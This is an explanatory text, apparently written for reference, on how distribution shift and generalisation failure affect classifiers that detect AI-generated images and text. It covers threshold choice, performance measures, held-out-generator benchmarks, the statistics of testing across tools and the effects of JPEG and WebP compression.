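# Distribution shift and generalisation failure in tests of content classifiers on unseen inputs

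## What does it mean for a content classifier to fail on unseen inputs?

A content classifier is a model that gives a file or text a score for belonging to a category, such as "AI-generated", "hateful", "sexual" or "violent". Social media platforms run classifiers on uploads to decide what to remove, label or pass to a human reviewer, and news desks use them to screen pictures of doubtful origin. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, then test it on others that they kept out of training. If the test examples come from the same sources as the training data, the results are often excellent. The results usually get worse, sometimes much worse, when the test includes images from a generator that was not in the training data, recordings in another audio format, or posts from another community.

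The performance gap is the difference between a classifier's result on the original test and its result on new inputs. Researchers sometimes attribute it to distribution shift, meaning that the test data differ from the training data, and sometimes to generalisation failure, meaning that the classifier learned cues that do not hold for the new inputs. Both explanations can apply to the same gap. A gap can also have other causes, such as a badly chosen decision threshold or an original test that overstated the classifier's performance.

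### From a score to a decision

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, followed the usual procedure with detectors of AI-generated art. They took five existing image-recognition networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a single linear layer on top of each. The layer computes a number, z, for each image, and the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a score between 0 and 1. The training set contained 35,000 human artworks and 70,000 images from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

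A classifier gives each item a score and flags the item if the score is above a chosen threshold. Thakur and colleagues tried 99 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 on a separate validation set. For each detector, they chose the threshold with the highest average of the share of AI images flagged and the share of human images let through. They then kept that threshold fixed for every later image, whatever tool had made it. The threshold was 0.58 for the detector built on EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network.

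Averaging the two rates treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are. Fraud screening may accept more false alarms to miss fewer fakes, as the same chapter points out, while art authentication needs very few false alarms, because each one labels a human artist's work as synthetic. Another way to choose a threshold is to set a tolerable false alarm rate, say 5%, and accept the resulting detection rate.

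### Measures of performance

| Measure | Meaning | Depends on the chosen threshold? | Depends on prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of target items that the classifier flags | Yes | No |
| False positive rate | Share of other items that it wrongly flags | Yes | No |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that truly are targets | Yes | Yes |
| AUC | Chance that a random target item scores above a random other item | No | No |
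| PR-AUC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | No | Yes |
| Equal error rate (EER) | Error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent | No | No |

Prevalence is the share of items that truly belong to the target class. It may be a half in a test set and one in a hundred on a platform. Recall and the false positive rate each concern one class only, so the mix of classes leaves them alone. Precision combines the two classes. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F,

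precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. When 1% of items are synthetic, only about 48% of the items it flags are synthetic. On a test set that is half synthetic and half real, that figure would be about 99%.

AUC and PR-AUC both summarise performance across all thresholds, but they have different chance levels. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the prevalence of targets. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that its PR-AUC equals the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.09 when there are ten other items for every target. A PR-AUC is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accordingly uses 0.254, the share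 of synthetic images, as its chance level.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact relation between AUC and PR-AUC. AUC is one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each target item in turn. PR-AUC uses the same rates, but divides each by the share of all items that score above that threshold, then multiplies the average by 1 − π, the share of non-target items, before subtracting it from one. Mistakes among the highest scores therefore count more in PR-AUC, while AUC weights all mistakes equally. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall curves when the target class is rare. McDermott and colleagues reject this as a general rule, arguing that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter in use, which rarity does not determine.

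Research on synthetic speech has long relied on the EER, which *HISPASpoof* (2025), a study of Spanish speech, defines as the point where the rate of accepted fakes equals the rate of rejected genuine recordings. Finding that point requires the test labels, so a deployed system would not have known which threshold to use. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how a long-running challenge for speech detectors replaced the EER as its main measure with a weighted sum of the miss and false-alarm rates. The organisers count a missed fake as ten times as serious as a false alarm and assume that 5% of the traffic is fake. Genuine speech is then 19 times as common as fake speech, so the false-alarm rate gets 1.9 times the weight of the miss rate. They compute the sum at the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, and again at a threshold fixed in advance. If the scores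 are supposed to be calibrated, the difference between the two sums shows how much a misplaced threshold adds to the weighted error, which neither AUC nor the EER measures.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for an item and y for its true label. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of item and label, and distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in the test. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, start from two equivalent ways of splitting it:

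P(x,y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

Any of four distributions can change. P(x) describes which items appear, P(y) is the prevalence of each class, P(x|y) describes what the items within each class are like, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the item.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), stays fixed. For example, Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. A hate-speech classifier trained before the change would then have received posts longer than any in its training data, although what makes a post hateful had not changed. González and colleagues use the Twitter example for opinions about politicians.

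The distribution of inputs within a class, P(x|y), can change. When a company releases a new image generator, fakes look different while photographs look the same. When a platform starts recompressing every upload, both classes change.

The *prevalence* of a class, P(y), can change. Before an election, synthetic images might go from 1% to 10% of political posts, while the fakes and the photographs each look as they did before. An operator who knows the new prevalence can correct for it, but the system may then abstain on more inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this effect on CLINC, a collection of user queries, some of which fall outside what the system can handle. When such queries made up 30% of the traffic, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought it back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries and abstained on the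 rest.

When a platform rewrites its policy, the labelling rule, P(y|x), can change, so that a picture it used to allow becomes a violation. *Case as Judge* (2026) treats every moderation label as dependent on the policy in force, since a revision can add labels or move the boundaries of old ones. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that even human reviewers easily misjudge an image when a minor clause changes the right answer. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trace many failures of safety classifiers for language models to a mismatch between the policy that the classifier learned and the one that its operator wants. Reweighting cannot correct this mismatch if the inputs look the same as before. In the tests of *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating with new labels restored precision after a mild shift only by roughly halving the share of queries answered, and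 after a stronger shift the recalibrated system answered none.

The boundaries between these kinds of shift are less clean than the formulas suggest. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed a common terminology, but a change in prevalence is still called "label shift", "target shift", "prior probability shift" and several other names. A change in prevalence also alters P(y|x). If an image's features are nine times as common among fakes as among photographs, the probability that it is fake is 90% in a collection that is half fake and about 8% in one that is 1% fake, even though "fake" means the same thing in both. A new generator can also alter P(y|x), because a picture that once could only have come from a camera may now come from a model. It is therefore safer to say that the labelling rule has changed only when someone has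 changed what the label means. Data alone may also not show which shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, data cannot distinguish a change in prevalence from covariate shift.

### Shift and failure

To say that a classifier has failed on unseen inputs, one needs a claim about which inputs it should cover. Distribution shift requires no such claim, because it is a difference between two bodies of data and one can establish it without running a classifier. Jia and colleagues judge every detection method by a bounded claim of this kind, and they consider the word "generalization" useful only when one states the shift. Suppose a detector misses many pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Given the same data and scores, it has failed if its maker offered it as a detector of AI-generated images, but not if its maker offered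 it as a detector of Stable Diffusion 2.1 images.

A test on held-out tools, meaning tools whose outputs the developers kept out of training and threshold setting, contains a distribution shift by design. The organisers of ASVspoof 5, for example, put eight methods of faking speech in the training set, eight others in the development set and a further 16 in the final test. Attributing a poor result on that test to distribution shift only restates the design, so it is not useful to ask whether the result shows distribution shift or generalisation failure.

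A distribution shift does not always cause a large drop in performance. Thakur and colleagues tested their detectors on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a generator new to the detectors. The best detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates they used to set the threshold) of 96.6% on images in the style of ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock prints, but 69.4% on images in the style of Realism.

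The remedy for a performance gap depends on its cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) make this point about prediction models in general in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Reweighting the old training data can help when familiar but difficult inputs have become more frequent. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, developers may need new labels or different features. They need new examples when the inputs are ones that training hardly covered.

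### A running example

A company sets the threshold on its AI-generated image detector so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs. In tests at that threshold, the detector catches 92% of fakes from tools that were in the training data, but 60% of fakes from a new tool. Out of 1,000 fakes, it would miss 80 from the familiar tools and 400 from the new one.

These figures are invented, but a real detector has shown the same pattern. The EfficientNet-B0 detector of Thakur and colleagues had 94.8% recall on images from familiar generators but only 47.5% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, while its false positive rate stayed near 4.3%. A drop like this has at least six possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

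1. The threshold is in the wrong place. The new fakes may still score above nearly all photographs, only lower than the old fakes did, so that the old threshold cuts through the middle of them. Another of Thakur and colleagues' detectors, built on the image-and-text model CLIP, fell from 99.7% recall to 56.8% with an AUC that was still 0.966. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) addresses this cause by adding a calibration step to nine off-the-shelf detectors.

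2. The mix of inputs changed. Averaged over the five detectors of Thakur and colleagues, recall on the new generator was 76% for ukiyo-e and 34% for Realism, so the share of each style in a test set can move the total a long way. A change of prevalence matters when the reported figure is precision, accuracy or PR-AUC. In the example, going from half fakes to 1% fakes would cut precision on the known tools from 95% to 16% and leave recall at 92%.

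3. The new inputs are harder. They may contain so little evidence of their origin that even a detector trained on them would miss many. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, set out to collect difficult cases, with high-quality generated images that closely match real ones in content and appearance. Existing detectors had a mean AUC of 0.716 on the resulting pool, against 0.871 on the data set's training images.

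4. The labelling rule changed. Whoever labelled the new test may count a photograph with an AI-generated sky as fake, where the earlier test counted it as genuine. Jia and colleagues call a file synthetic only if a generative step materially changed the property that the question concerns, which means that the same file can be synthetic for one purpose and genuine for another.

5. The 92% was too high to begin with. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one data set but has nothing to do with what the label means. If the original fakes differed from the photographs in subject, picture quality or file format, the detector could score well on that difference alone. Gushchin and colleagues see this weakness in many existing benchmarks. The 60% might then be closer to what the detector could do all along.

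6. The detector learned genuine traces of synthesis, but they belong to the old tools. Early detectors relied on patterns left by upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small internal image, and Jia and colleagues observe that such a detector could recognise one production pipeline more reliably than synthetic origin itself. A tool that works differently may leave no such pattern. If the company promised to detect AI-generated images in general, this would be a generalisation failure in the full sense.

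## How is a test with held-out tools built, and what has it found?

The detector in the running example catches 92% of fakes from familiar tools and 60% of fakes from a new one. The 60% may not be typical of new tools, since it comes from only one. If the new fakes also differ from the old ones in subject or file format, those differences could have caused some or all of the drop. A good test therefore covers several held-out tools and keeps everything else as constant as possible.

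### Building the test

The choice of tools should follow from the claim being tested. If a company offers a detector for AI-generated images in general, it needs to test it on generators of several designs and ages, including commercial ones. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) introduced AIGIBench, a benchmark (a public test set with fixed rules) that covers 25 generation methods. Nine date from 2022 or earlier, five from 2023 and 11 from 2024 or later. Existing detectors had serious difficulty with it, despite published accuracies above 95%.

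The builders then divide the tools between training and testing. If they divided the images at random, every tool would contribute to both sets, and the test would measure performance only on familiar tools. Developers also have to keep the held-out tools' outputs out of model selection, when they compare versions of a classifier and keep one.

Leaks at that stage are easy to miss. Pandey (2026) discloses one in *Déjà VAE*. The first version of the detector read the final layer of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network. Pandey switched to the network's intermediate layers after a pilot study with images from the test pools of two benchmarks, GenImage and Chameleon. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, mean recall over GenImage's eight generators rose from 79.5% to 87.5%. On Synthbuster, a set with nine generators that had played no part in the choice, mean recall fell from 85.7%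 to 84.5%, and recall on the worst generator fell from 69.7% to 35.1%. *AIGI-26* (2026), which tests detectors on 26 generators, prevents one kind of leak by using the weights from the last of 150 training epochs, so the epoch can't be chosen for its test results.

The threshold needs the same protection. Pandey sets it using only genuine photographs, at the score that 5% of a separate batch exceed. An operator can do the same, because genuine photographs are available long before the next generator is.

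If the genuine photographs in a test come from the archive that supplied the training photographs, the false positive rate may hold only for that archive. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) points out that OpenFake, a collection of about four million images, holds out the source of its genuine images as well as the generators.

A test should report results separately for each tool. If every generator is tested against the same set of photographs, a detector that wrongly flags many of those photographs loses accuracy on all generators at once, and a reader may attribute the loss to the generated images. Reporting recall for each tool and a single false positive rate for the photographs avoids this confusion. *AIGI-26* reports average precision, an estimate of PR-AUC, for each of its 26 generators, and separate accuracy figures for genuine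 and generated images.

The full version of the protocol repeats the procedure with a different tool left out each time. With ten tools, the developers train ten classifiers, each on nine tools, and test each classifier on the missing one, so the result does not depend on which tool they held out. Training this many classifiers takes considerable resources. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, used MAGE, a benchmark of text from 27 language models, but skipped two of its eight test conditions because those would have required training many separate classifiers.

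A less demanding design is to train a classifier on the output of one tool and test it on the output of all the others. Goria and Negri, in *The Generalization Gap in Synthetic Image Detection*, trace this design to a 2020 detector by S.-Y. Wang and colleagues, who trained only on images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older type of generator. The detector's accuracy exceeded 90% on other GANs, but later work found it much weaker on diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. The design measures how well a classifier that has learned the traces of one tool detects the output of others. A company that trains on every tool it can obtain needs the more demanding design.

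Developers can also leave out a whole family of generators. Goria and Negri trained linear classifiers on features from nine sources, once with GAN images as the only fakes and once with diffusion images added. They tested both versions on the same 212,802 images from AIGIBench. With features from CLIP, AUC was 0.606 without diffusion images in training and 0.749 with them. Swin V2, another pretrained network, gained much less, from 0.637 to 0.664, and dropped from first place among the nine sources to second, behind CLIP. The test images also include GAN images, so none of these figures measures performance on diffusion images alone.

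### When is a tool new?

Many image generators work mainly on a compressed representation, which a final component turns into pixels. In *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 21 generators by that component. Stable Diffusion and FLUX end in a decoder that expands a grid of numbers into an image. Emu3 and LlamaGen build images from a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens and end in a de-tokenizer, while GLIDE ends in a diffusion step that works on pixels. GANs such as GigaGAN go from random noise to an image in a single stage.

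Liu and colleagues passed ordinary photographs through the final component of one generator from each of the first three groups, then trained a detector to distinguish the altered photographs from the originals. The detector never trained on a fully generated image, and the altered and original photographs showed the same subjects. Trained on only 100 altered photographs from each group, it averaged 98.83% accuracy on 22 test sets from generators that were not used to make its training images.

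One of those generators makes satellite pictures and was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 2. Its name and subject matter were new, but accuracy on its four test sets was between 98.6% and 99.6%, compared with 99.1% on Stable Diffusion 2. A test that counted it as an unseen tool would mostly have measured performance on a familiar process.

A detector can also fail on a new version of a familiar tool. Pandey tested images by compressing and decoding them again with an autoencoder (an encoder and its matching decoder). An image fresh from the same decoder changes very little, while a photograph changes more. The method requires no training, and with the generator's exact decoder it caught 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a 5% false alarm rate. With nearly identical decoders, it caught 7–42%. The official release of Stable Diffusion XL contains two autoencoders whose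 weights differ slightly. In the main comparison, the method caught 7% of the Stable Diffusion XL images in Synthbuster with one and all of them with the other. Pandey tried the second only after a prediction about the first had failed, so this explanation was found after the result.

The two studies' results seem to conflict because their detectors use different traces. One detector measures whether an image is stable under a particular decoder. The other, which Liu and colleagues trained on the Stable Diffusion 2.1 decoder alone, learned some visible by-product that many final components share. It reached 99.6% accuracy on DALL·E 2 and 99.7% on Emu3, even though those tools end in other kinds of component. Whether a tool counts as new therefore depends on the detector as well as on the tool's ancestry.

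A benchmark can be less varied than its number of tools suggests, because some tools are related. Three of GenImage's eight generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, use the same autoencoder, so a detector trained on the first and tested on the other seven faces at most five with a different autoencoder. Tools can also share a base model, as many community fine-tunes do, and models fine-tuned on the same pictures may share subjects and lighting even if their base models differ. Builders who know of such links should hold out the related tools together. The makers of Midjourney and Adobe Firefly do not publish their architectures, so outsiders can only guess which other tools they are related to. In Pandey's tests, detection using the Stable Diffusion 2 decoder caught 91% of Midjourney v5 images, which suggests that the two are related but does not prove it.

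### Holding the subject fixed

People use different tools for different things, so a collection of images from a new generator may contain more portraits or fantasy scenes than the training data. Thakur and colleagues controlled for this in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test described earlier. They derived text prompts from human artworks held out of training (reverse prompting) and gave the prompts to the generator. The resulting 10,000 images, in ten styles, matched the human works in subject, so the detectors could not use subject to separate the classes. The new generator also differed substantially from the training generators, because it uses a transformer where they used a U-Net, an older network design.

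A prompt fixes only what words convey, so a painting and its generated counterpart can still differ in composition, palette and brushwork, and a detector may use those differences. Matching new fakes to human works also does not match them to the old fakes, which requires giving every tool the same prompts. Synthbuster does this with nine generators, each of which produced 1,000 images from descriptions of the same 1,000 photographs.

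Liu and colleagues ran three more generators on the Synthbuster prompts. But for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, they used short descriptions from a language model and a different set of photographs. They argue that the difference in content does not affect the evaluation because their detector responds to traces of the generator, but this assumes that the detector works as intended, which the test ought to establish.

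How the genuine images are prepared can also change which detector scores higher. Synthbuster's photographs are far larger than most of its fakes, and Pandey matched the sizes in two ways. When the photographs were shrunk, the new detector's recall was 4.4 points higher than that of SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 generated images, but it was 9.7 points lower when they were cropped.

### Tool and subject as separate axes

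A stricter design varies both factors on purpose. Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, define the task with two sets, the generators G and the subject domains S. Training and test must have no generator in common and no domain in common:

G_train ∩ G_test = ∅ and S_train ∩ S_test = ∅

Their detector, FusionDetect, combines features from CLIP and DINOv2, another pretrained vision network. They trained it on 30,000 genuine images and 30,000 fakes, all generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Its accuracy was 83.0% on GenImage, 83.2% on another benchmark, ImagiNet, and 76.3% on Chameleon, whose images come from the web. SSP, the closest competitor, scored 93.3%, 78.0% and 59.6% after training on the same data. FusionDetect's accuracy thus varied much less across the benchmarks, although SSP was ten points better on GenImage, the one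 most researchers had been using.

The experiment does not quite meet the definition. The training set included samples from GenImage and ImagiNet, and fakes made with prompts derived from Chameleon, so all three tests covered subject matter related to the training data. The three sets also differ in their generators, so a fall in performance from one to another could come from the subject matter or the generators. Amanzadi and colleagues also built OmniGen, a benchmark with 12 recent generators and varied subjects. FusionDetect's accuracy on it was 4.48% higher than its competitors'.

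Tests on text can separate the effects of new domains and new generators more cleanly. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a standard language model, to classify texts as human-written, machine-written or mixed. They used the FAID benchmark, which covers all four combinations of familiar and new domains and generators. The familiar domains are student theses and paper abstracts, and the new one is essays for the IELTS English test. The familiar generators belong to the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families, and the new ones are Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

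| Accuracy on FAID | Familiar generators | New generators |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| New domain | 72.7% | 67.7% |

New generators alone lowered the score by one percentage point, and the new domain alone lowered it by 21. Together they lowered it by 26, from 93.7% to 67.7%, which is slightly more than the sum of the separate drops. The table covers only one new domain and three new generator families, so it cannot prove that a new domain always lowers scores more than new generators do. It does show that a test that varied both at once could be badly misleading, because someone who saw only the combined drop might well have blamed the new generators.

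Shen and colleagues also kept MAGE's 27 generators fixed and left out one of its ten domains at a time. At a 1% false positive rate, mean recall on the left-out domains was 58.8%, whereas a detector trained on all ten domains reached 80.1% on the benchmark's standard test. Recall ranged from 86.6% on posts from a Reddit debating forum to 27.4% on news articles. Human texts caused much of the problem, because the detectors gave 60.4% of those from left-out domains a machine-written score of at least 0.95.

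A new domain changes the genuine items as well as the fakes, whereas a new tool changes only the fakes. A test on a new domain that reports only recall at the old threshold would therefore miss genuine items wrongly flagged as fake.

### Detectors as shipped

Many users download a detector and run it without retraining. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 published methods this way in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. Some methods had several versions, giving 23 detector variants in all. The team ran these on 12 data sets covering 291 generators, without changing any weights and with a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Four of the ten authors, including the first, list affiliations with scam.ai, a company that works on deepfake detection, and most of the others with American universities. The company may have a commercial interest in how free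 detectors perform, and the study covers no proprietary ones.

Mean accuracy across the data sets ranged from 37.5% for CNNSpot, an early detector trained on GAN images, to 75.0% for Community Forensics, which was trained on images from a wide range of generators. (A results table in the same paper lists 78.0% for Community Forensics.) The ranking of the detectors changed from one data set to the next. Ren and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two data sets rank the detectors identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Across all pairs of data sets, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. The detector SAFE had 99.8% accuracy on its best data set and 3.2% on its worst.

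Training data made a large difference. Three variants of a detector called AIDE differ only in their training images. All three scored above 98% on GenImage, but on MNW, a set with 46 generators, the variant trained on GenImage scored 53.5% and the one trained on ProGAN scored 4.7%.

The detectors' average accuracy was 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the paper reports only 18–30% on the hardest commercial generators, including 18% on Firefly v4, 21% on Flux Dev and 24% on Midjourney v7. The average fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020–2021 to about 38% on those released in 2024. But a few detectors remained nearly perfect on many recent generators, while others failed almost completely.

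The study is a good guide to what a user can expect from a free detector left on its original settings, but it cannot identify the cause of a low score. Some detectors may only have had a misplaced threshold, since Ren and colleagues found pairs of detector and data set with an AUC above 0.8 but accuracy below 50%. The mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tools in each data set also varied by detector. For example, the AIDE variant that scored 99.7% on GenImage had been trained on it. Newer generators also tend to appear in newer data sets, which have different photographs and file processing.

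The paper describes its test sets as balanced, but scores such as 3.2% make more sense if some sets contained almost nothing but fakes. On a balanced set, a detector that labels every image genuine still has 50% accuracy, so one that scores 3.2% would have to mislabel nearly every image, genuine or fake. A detector that catches 20% of fakes and clears 98% of photographs would have 59% accuracy on a balanced set and 20% on a set of fakes. The difference in accuracy between the easiest data set, at 80%, and the hardest, at 38%, may therefore come partly from their different proportions of fakes.

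More recent detectors do much better on some benchmarks. *SlopeGuard* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 97.5% on AIGCDetectBench and more than 90% on 16 of its 17 generators.

### Found content

Some test builders collect fakes that are already in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection platform. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. A detector that loses half of a nearly perfect AUC is close to guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors fine-tuned on the new data did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detection system, no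 commercial system reached 90% accuracy on this collection.

Found content comes closest to what a platform or a news desk receives. It is also the hardest evidence to interpret, because the tools, subjects, languages, editing and compression all change together. Test builders usually have no record of how a file was made, so some labels are based on judgement, and nobody can reliably sort the fakes by the tool that made them.

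Unintended differences in how images were collected can make a test result too high or too low. The Chameleon collection contains 14,863 genuine and 11,170 generated images from the web. Pandey found that every genuine image is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one generated image is. A rule based on width alone would therefore classify the collection almost perfectly.

The size of the fall varies greatly between detectors. At a 5% false alarm rate, SimLBR's recall was 85.3% on GenImage and 84.0% on Chameleon, while the recall of Pandey's detector fell from 87.5% to 33.9%. Liu and colleagues' detector was 97.6%, 98.4% and 99.3% accurate on collections from Reddit, Facebook and Twitter. RINE, an older detector based on CLIP, was between 52% and 71% accurate on the same three. The training collection also matters. Goria and Negri cite a result from OpenFake's creators, measured by F1, the harmonic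 mean of precision and recall. A network trained on OpenFake scored 0.99 on OpenFake's own test images and 0.86 on images from social media, where a detector trained on GenImage scored 0.08.

The British government is preparing a test of deepfake detection organised around how deepfakes are used. The UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, a web page from February 2026, describes an evaluation framework from the Home Office, the Alan Turing Institute and several other public bodies, covering problems such as impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* quotes the Home Office's aim of consistent standards for every type of detection technology. The government promises standards for industry once the results are complete, but its page gives no scores, test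 method or list of generators. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Deepfake detection technology*, published in March 2026, is a study of the detection market.

### How many tools are enough?

Suppose the company in the running example tests its detector on 1,000 fakes from the new tool and catches 600, a recall of 60%. Another 1,000 fakes from the same tool would give a slightly different result by chance. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the company knows its recall on this tool quite precisely.

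Its recall on new tools in general is another matter. Suppose the company tests ten new tools with 1,000 fakes each, and mean recall is again 60%. Let K be the number of tools, n the number of fakes from each, p the typical recall, and τ the standard deviation of true recall between tools. If the tools are independent draws from some wider population of tools, then approximately

standard error of the mean = √( τ²/K + p(1 − p)/(nK) ).

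With a spread τ of 25 points, the first term gives 25/√10, or 7.9 points, and the second adds almost nothing. Testing 10,000 fakes per tool instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error from 7.92 to 7.91 points. Testing 40 tools with only 100 fakes each would reduce it to 4.0 points and use fewer than half as many images as the original test. For ten tools, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 78%. This interval is for the average over all tools of the kind sampled, and the next tool could fall well outside it.

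A spread of 25 points is realistic for many detectors. Liu and colleagues tested RINE on ten generators with one shared set of photographs, and its accuracy ranged from 42% to 91%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. The photographs make up half of each test and contribute the same amount to every accuracy figure, so the standard deviation of recall must be twice as large, about 35 points. The same calculation gives about 21 points for BFree, the strongest of the older detectors in that comparison. It gives less than two points for the detector that Liu and colleagues trained on 300 altered photographs, so ten tools would be plenty for testing that detector. The formula also applies to subject matter. In the MAGE experiment of Shen and colleagues, recall had a standard deviation of 17 points across the ten left-out domains, so the mean of 58.8% has a standard error of about 5 points.

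Published confidence intervals often leave out the error that comes from the choice of generators. Pandey reports that the new detector's mean recall on GenImage was 2.3 points above SimLBR's, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.7. Pandey calculated the interval by resampling images and states that it reflects only the sampling of images. It indicates that the lead would probably hold on new images from the same eight generators, but a ninth generator could still reverse it.

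The standard error is larger when some of the tools share ancestry. If the ten tools are five pairs of close relatives, and recall has a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, they provide about as much information as 5.3 unrelated tools, because 10/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3. The standard error then rises from 8 points to 11.

Even this figure applies to future tools only if they come from the same population as the tested ones. Researchers choose generators that are popular, free or easy to automate, and generators change over time. If the decline by release year that Ren and colleagues observed reflects a real trend in the tools, an average over generators from 2020 to 2024 will overstate performance on later ones, however many generators the test includes.

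### The mean and the worst tool

Two detectors with similar mean recall can differ greatly on the tools they handle worst. On GenImage, Pandey's detector and SimLBR had mean recalls of 87.5% and 85.3%, but their recalls on the generator each handled worst were 64.2% and 45.0%. The worst case matters most when the people making fakes can choose their tool. In the threat model of Thakur and colleagues, a producer of synthetic art can evade a detector without technical skill by using a newer generator that anyone can download.

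The minimum tends to fall as a benchmark adds tools, though, even if the detector stays the same. If a detector's recall across tools roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 25 points, its lowest recall will average about 22% with ten tools and about 10% with 26. Worst-tool figures are therefore comparable only between detectors tested on the same tools, and a single odd data set can determine them.

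The plain mean gives every tool equal weight. An operator who knows roughly how much people use each tool can weight the results accordingly. In the running example, overall recall would be about 89% if the new tool made 10% of the fakes on a platform, and 76% if it made half of them. The operator needs the separate result for each tool to calculate either figure.

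## What does a change of file format reveal?

In the running example, the drop in recall from 92% to 60% may come from the file format rather than the new tool. Suppose the photographs were JPEGs and the familiar fakes were PNGs, but the new tool's fakes arrived as JPEGs. The detector could then have identified many of the familiar fakes by their format. Testers can check for this by saving the same images in another format and scoring them again. The pictures look the same, so a change in score must come from their encoding history, the sequence of formats, compressions and resizings each file has been through.

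### What each format does to an image

A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A frequency transform, the discrete cosine transform, turns the 64 values in a block into 64 coefficients. One coefficient represents the block's average, and the others represent patterns that range from broad gradients to fine checks. Most of the loss happens in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient F by a number Q from a table and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies by Q again:

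decoded coefficient = Q × round(F / Q)

A JPEG encoder divides each frequency coefficient, F, by an entry, Q, in a quantisation table and rounds the result, which the decoder then multiplies by Q. If F is 37 and Q is 10, the decoded value is 40. If a fine pattern has an F of 6 and a Q of 40, the decoded value is 0 and the pattern disappears. Encoders usually derive the table from a quality factor between 1 and 100, and a lower factor gives larger values of Q.

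The decoded image therefore has coefficients that cluster at multiples of Q, less fine detail than the original, and faint edges every eight pixels where the blocks meet. Compressing the image again with a different table adds peaks and gaps to the distribution of coefficients. People rarely notice these traces at high quality, but a neural network can learn them easily.

PNG stores every pixel exactly, so converting a JPEG to PNG adds no traces and keeps the JPEG's block edges and clustered coefficients. The file extension is therefore a poor guide to encoding history. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) left out the Adobe Firefly images of the Synthbuster benchmark because the files, although saved as PNGs, turned out to be JPEGs.

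WebP has a lossless mode, but websites mostly use the lossy one. The encoder predicts each block from neighbouring pixels, transforms the prediction error in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and quantises the result. A filter then smooths the edges between blocks. Like JPEG, lossy WebP removes fine detail, but it leaves a different pattern.

### How format becomes a shortcut

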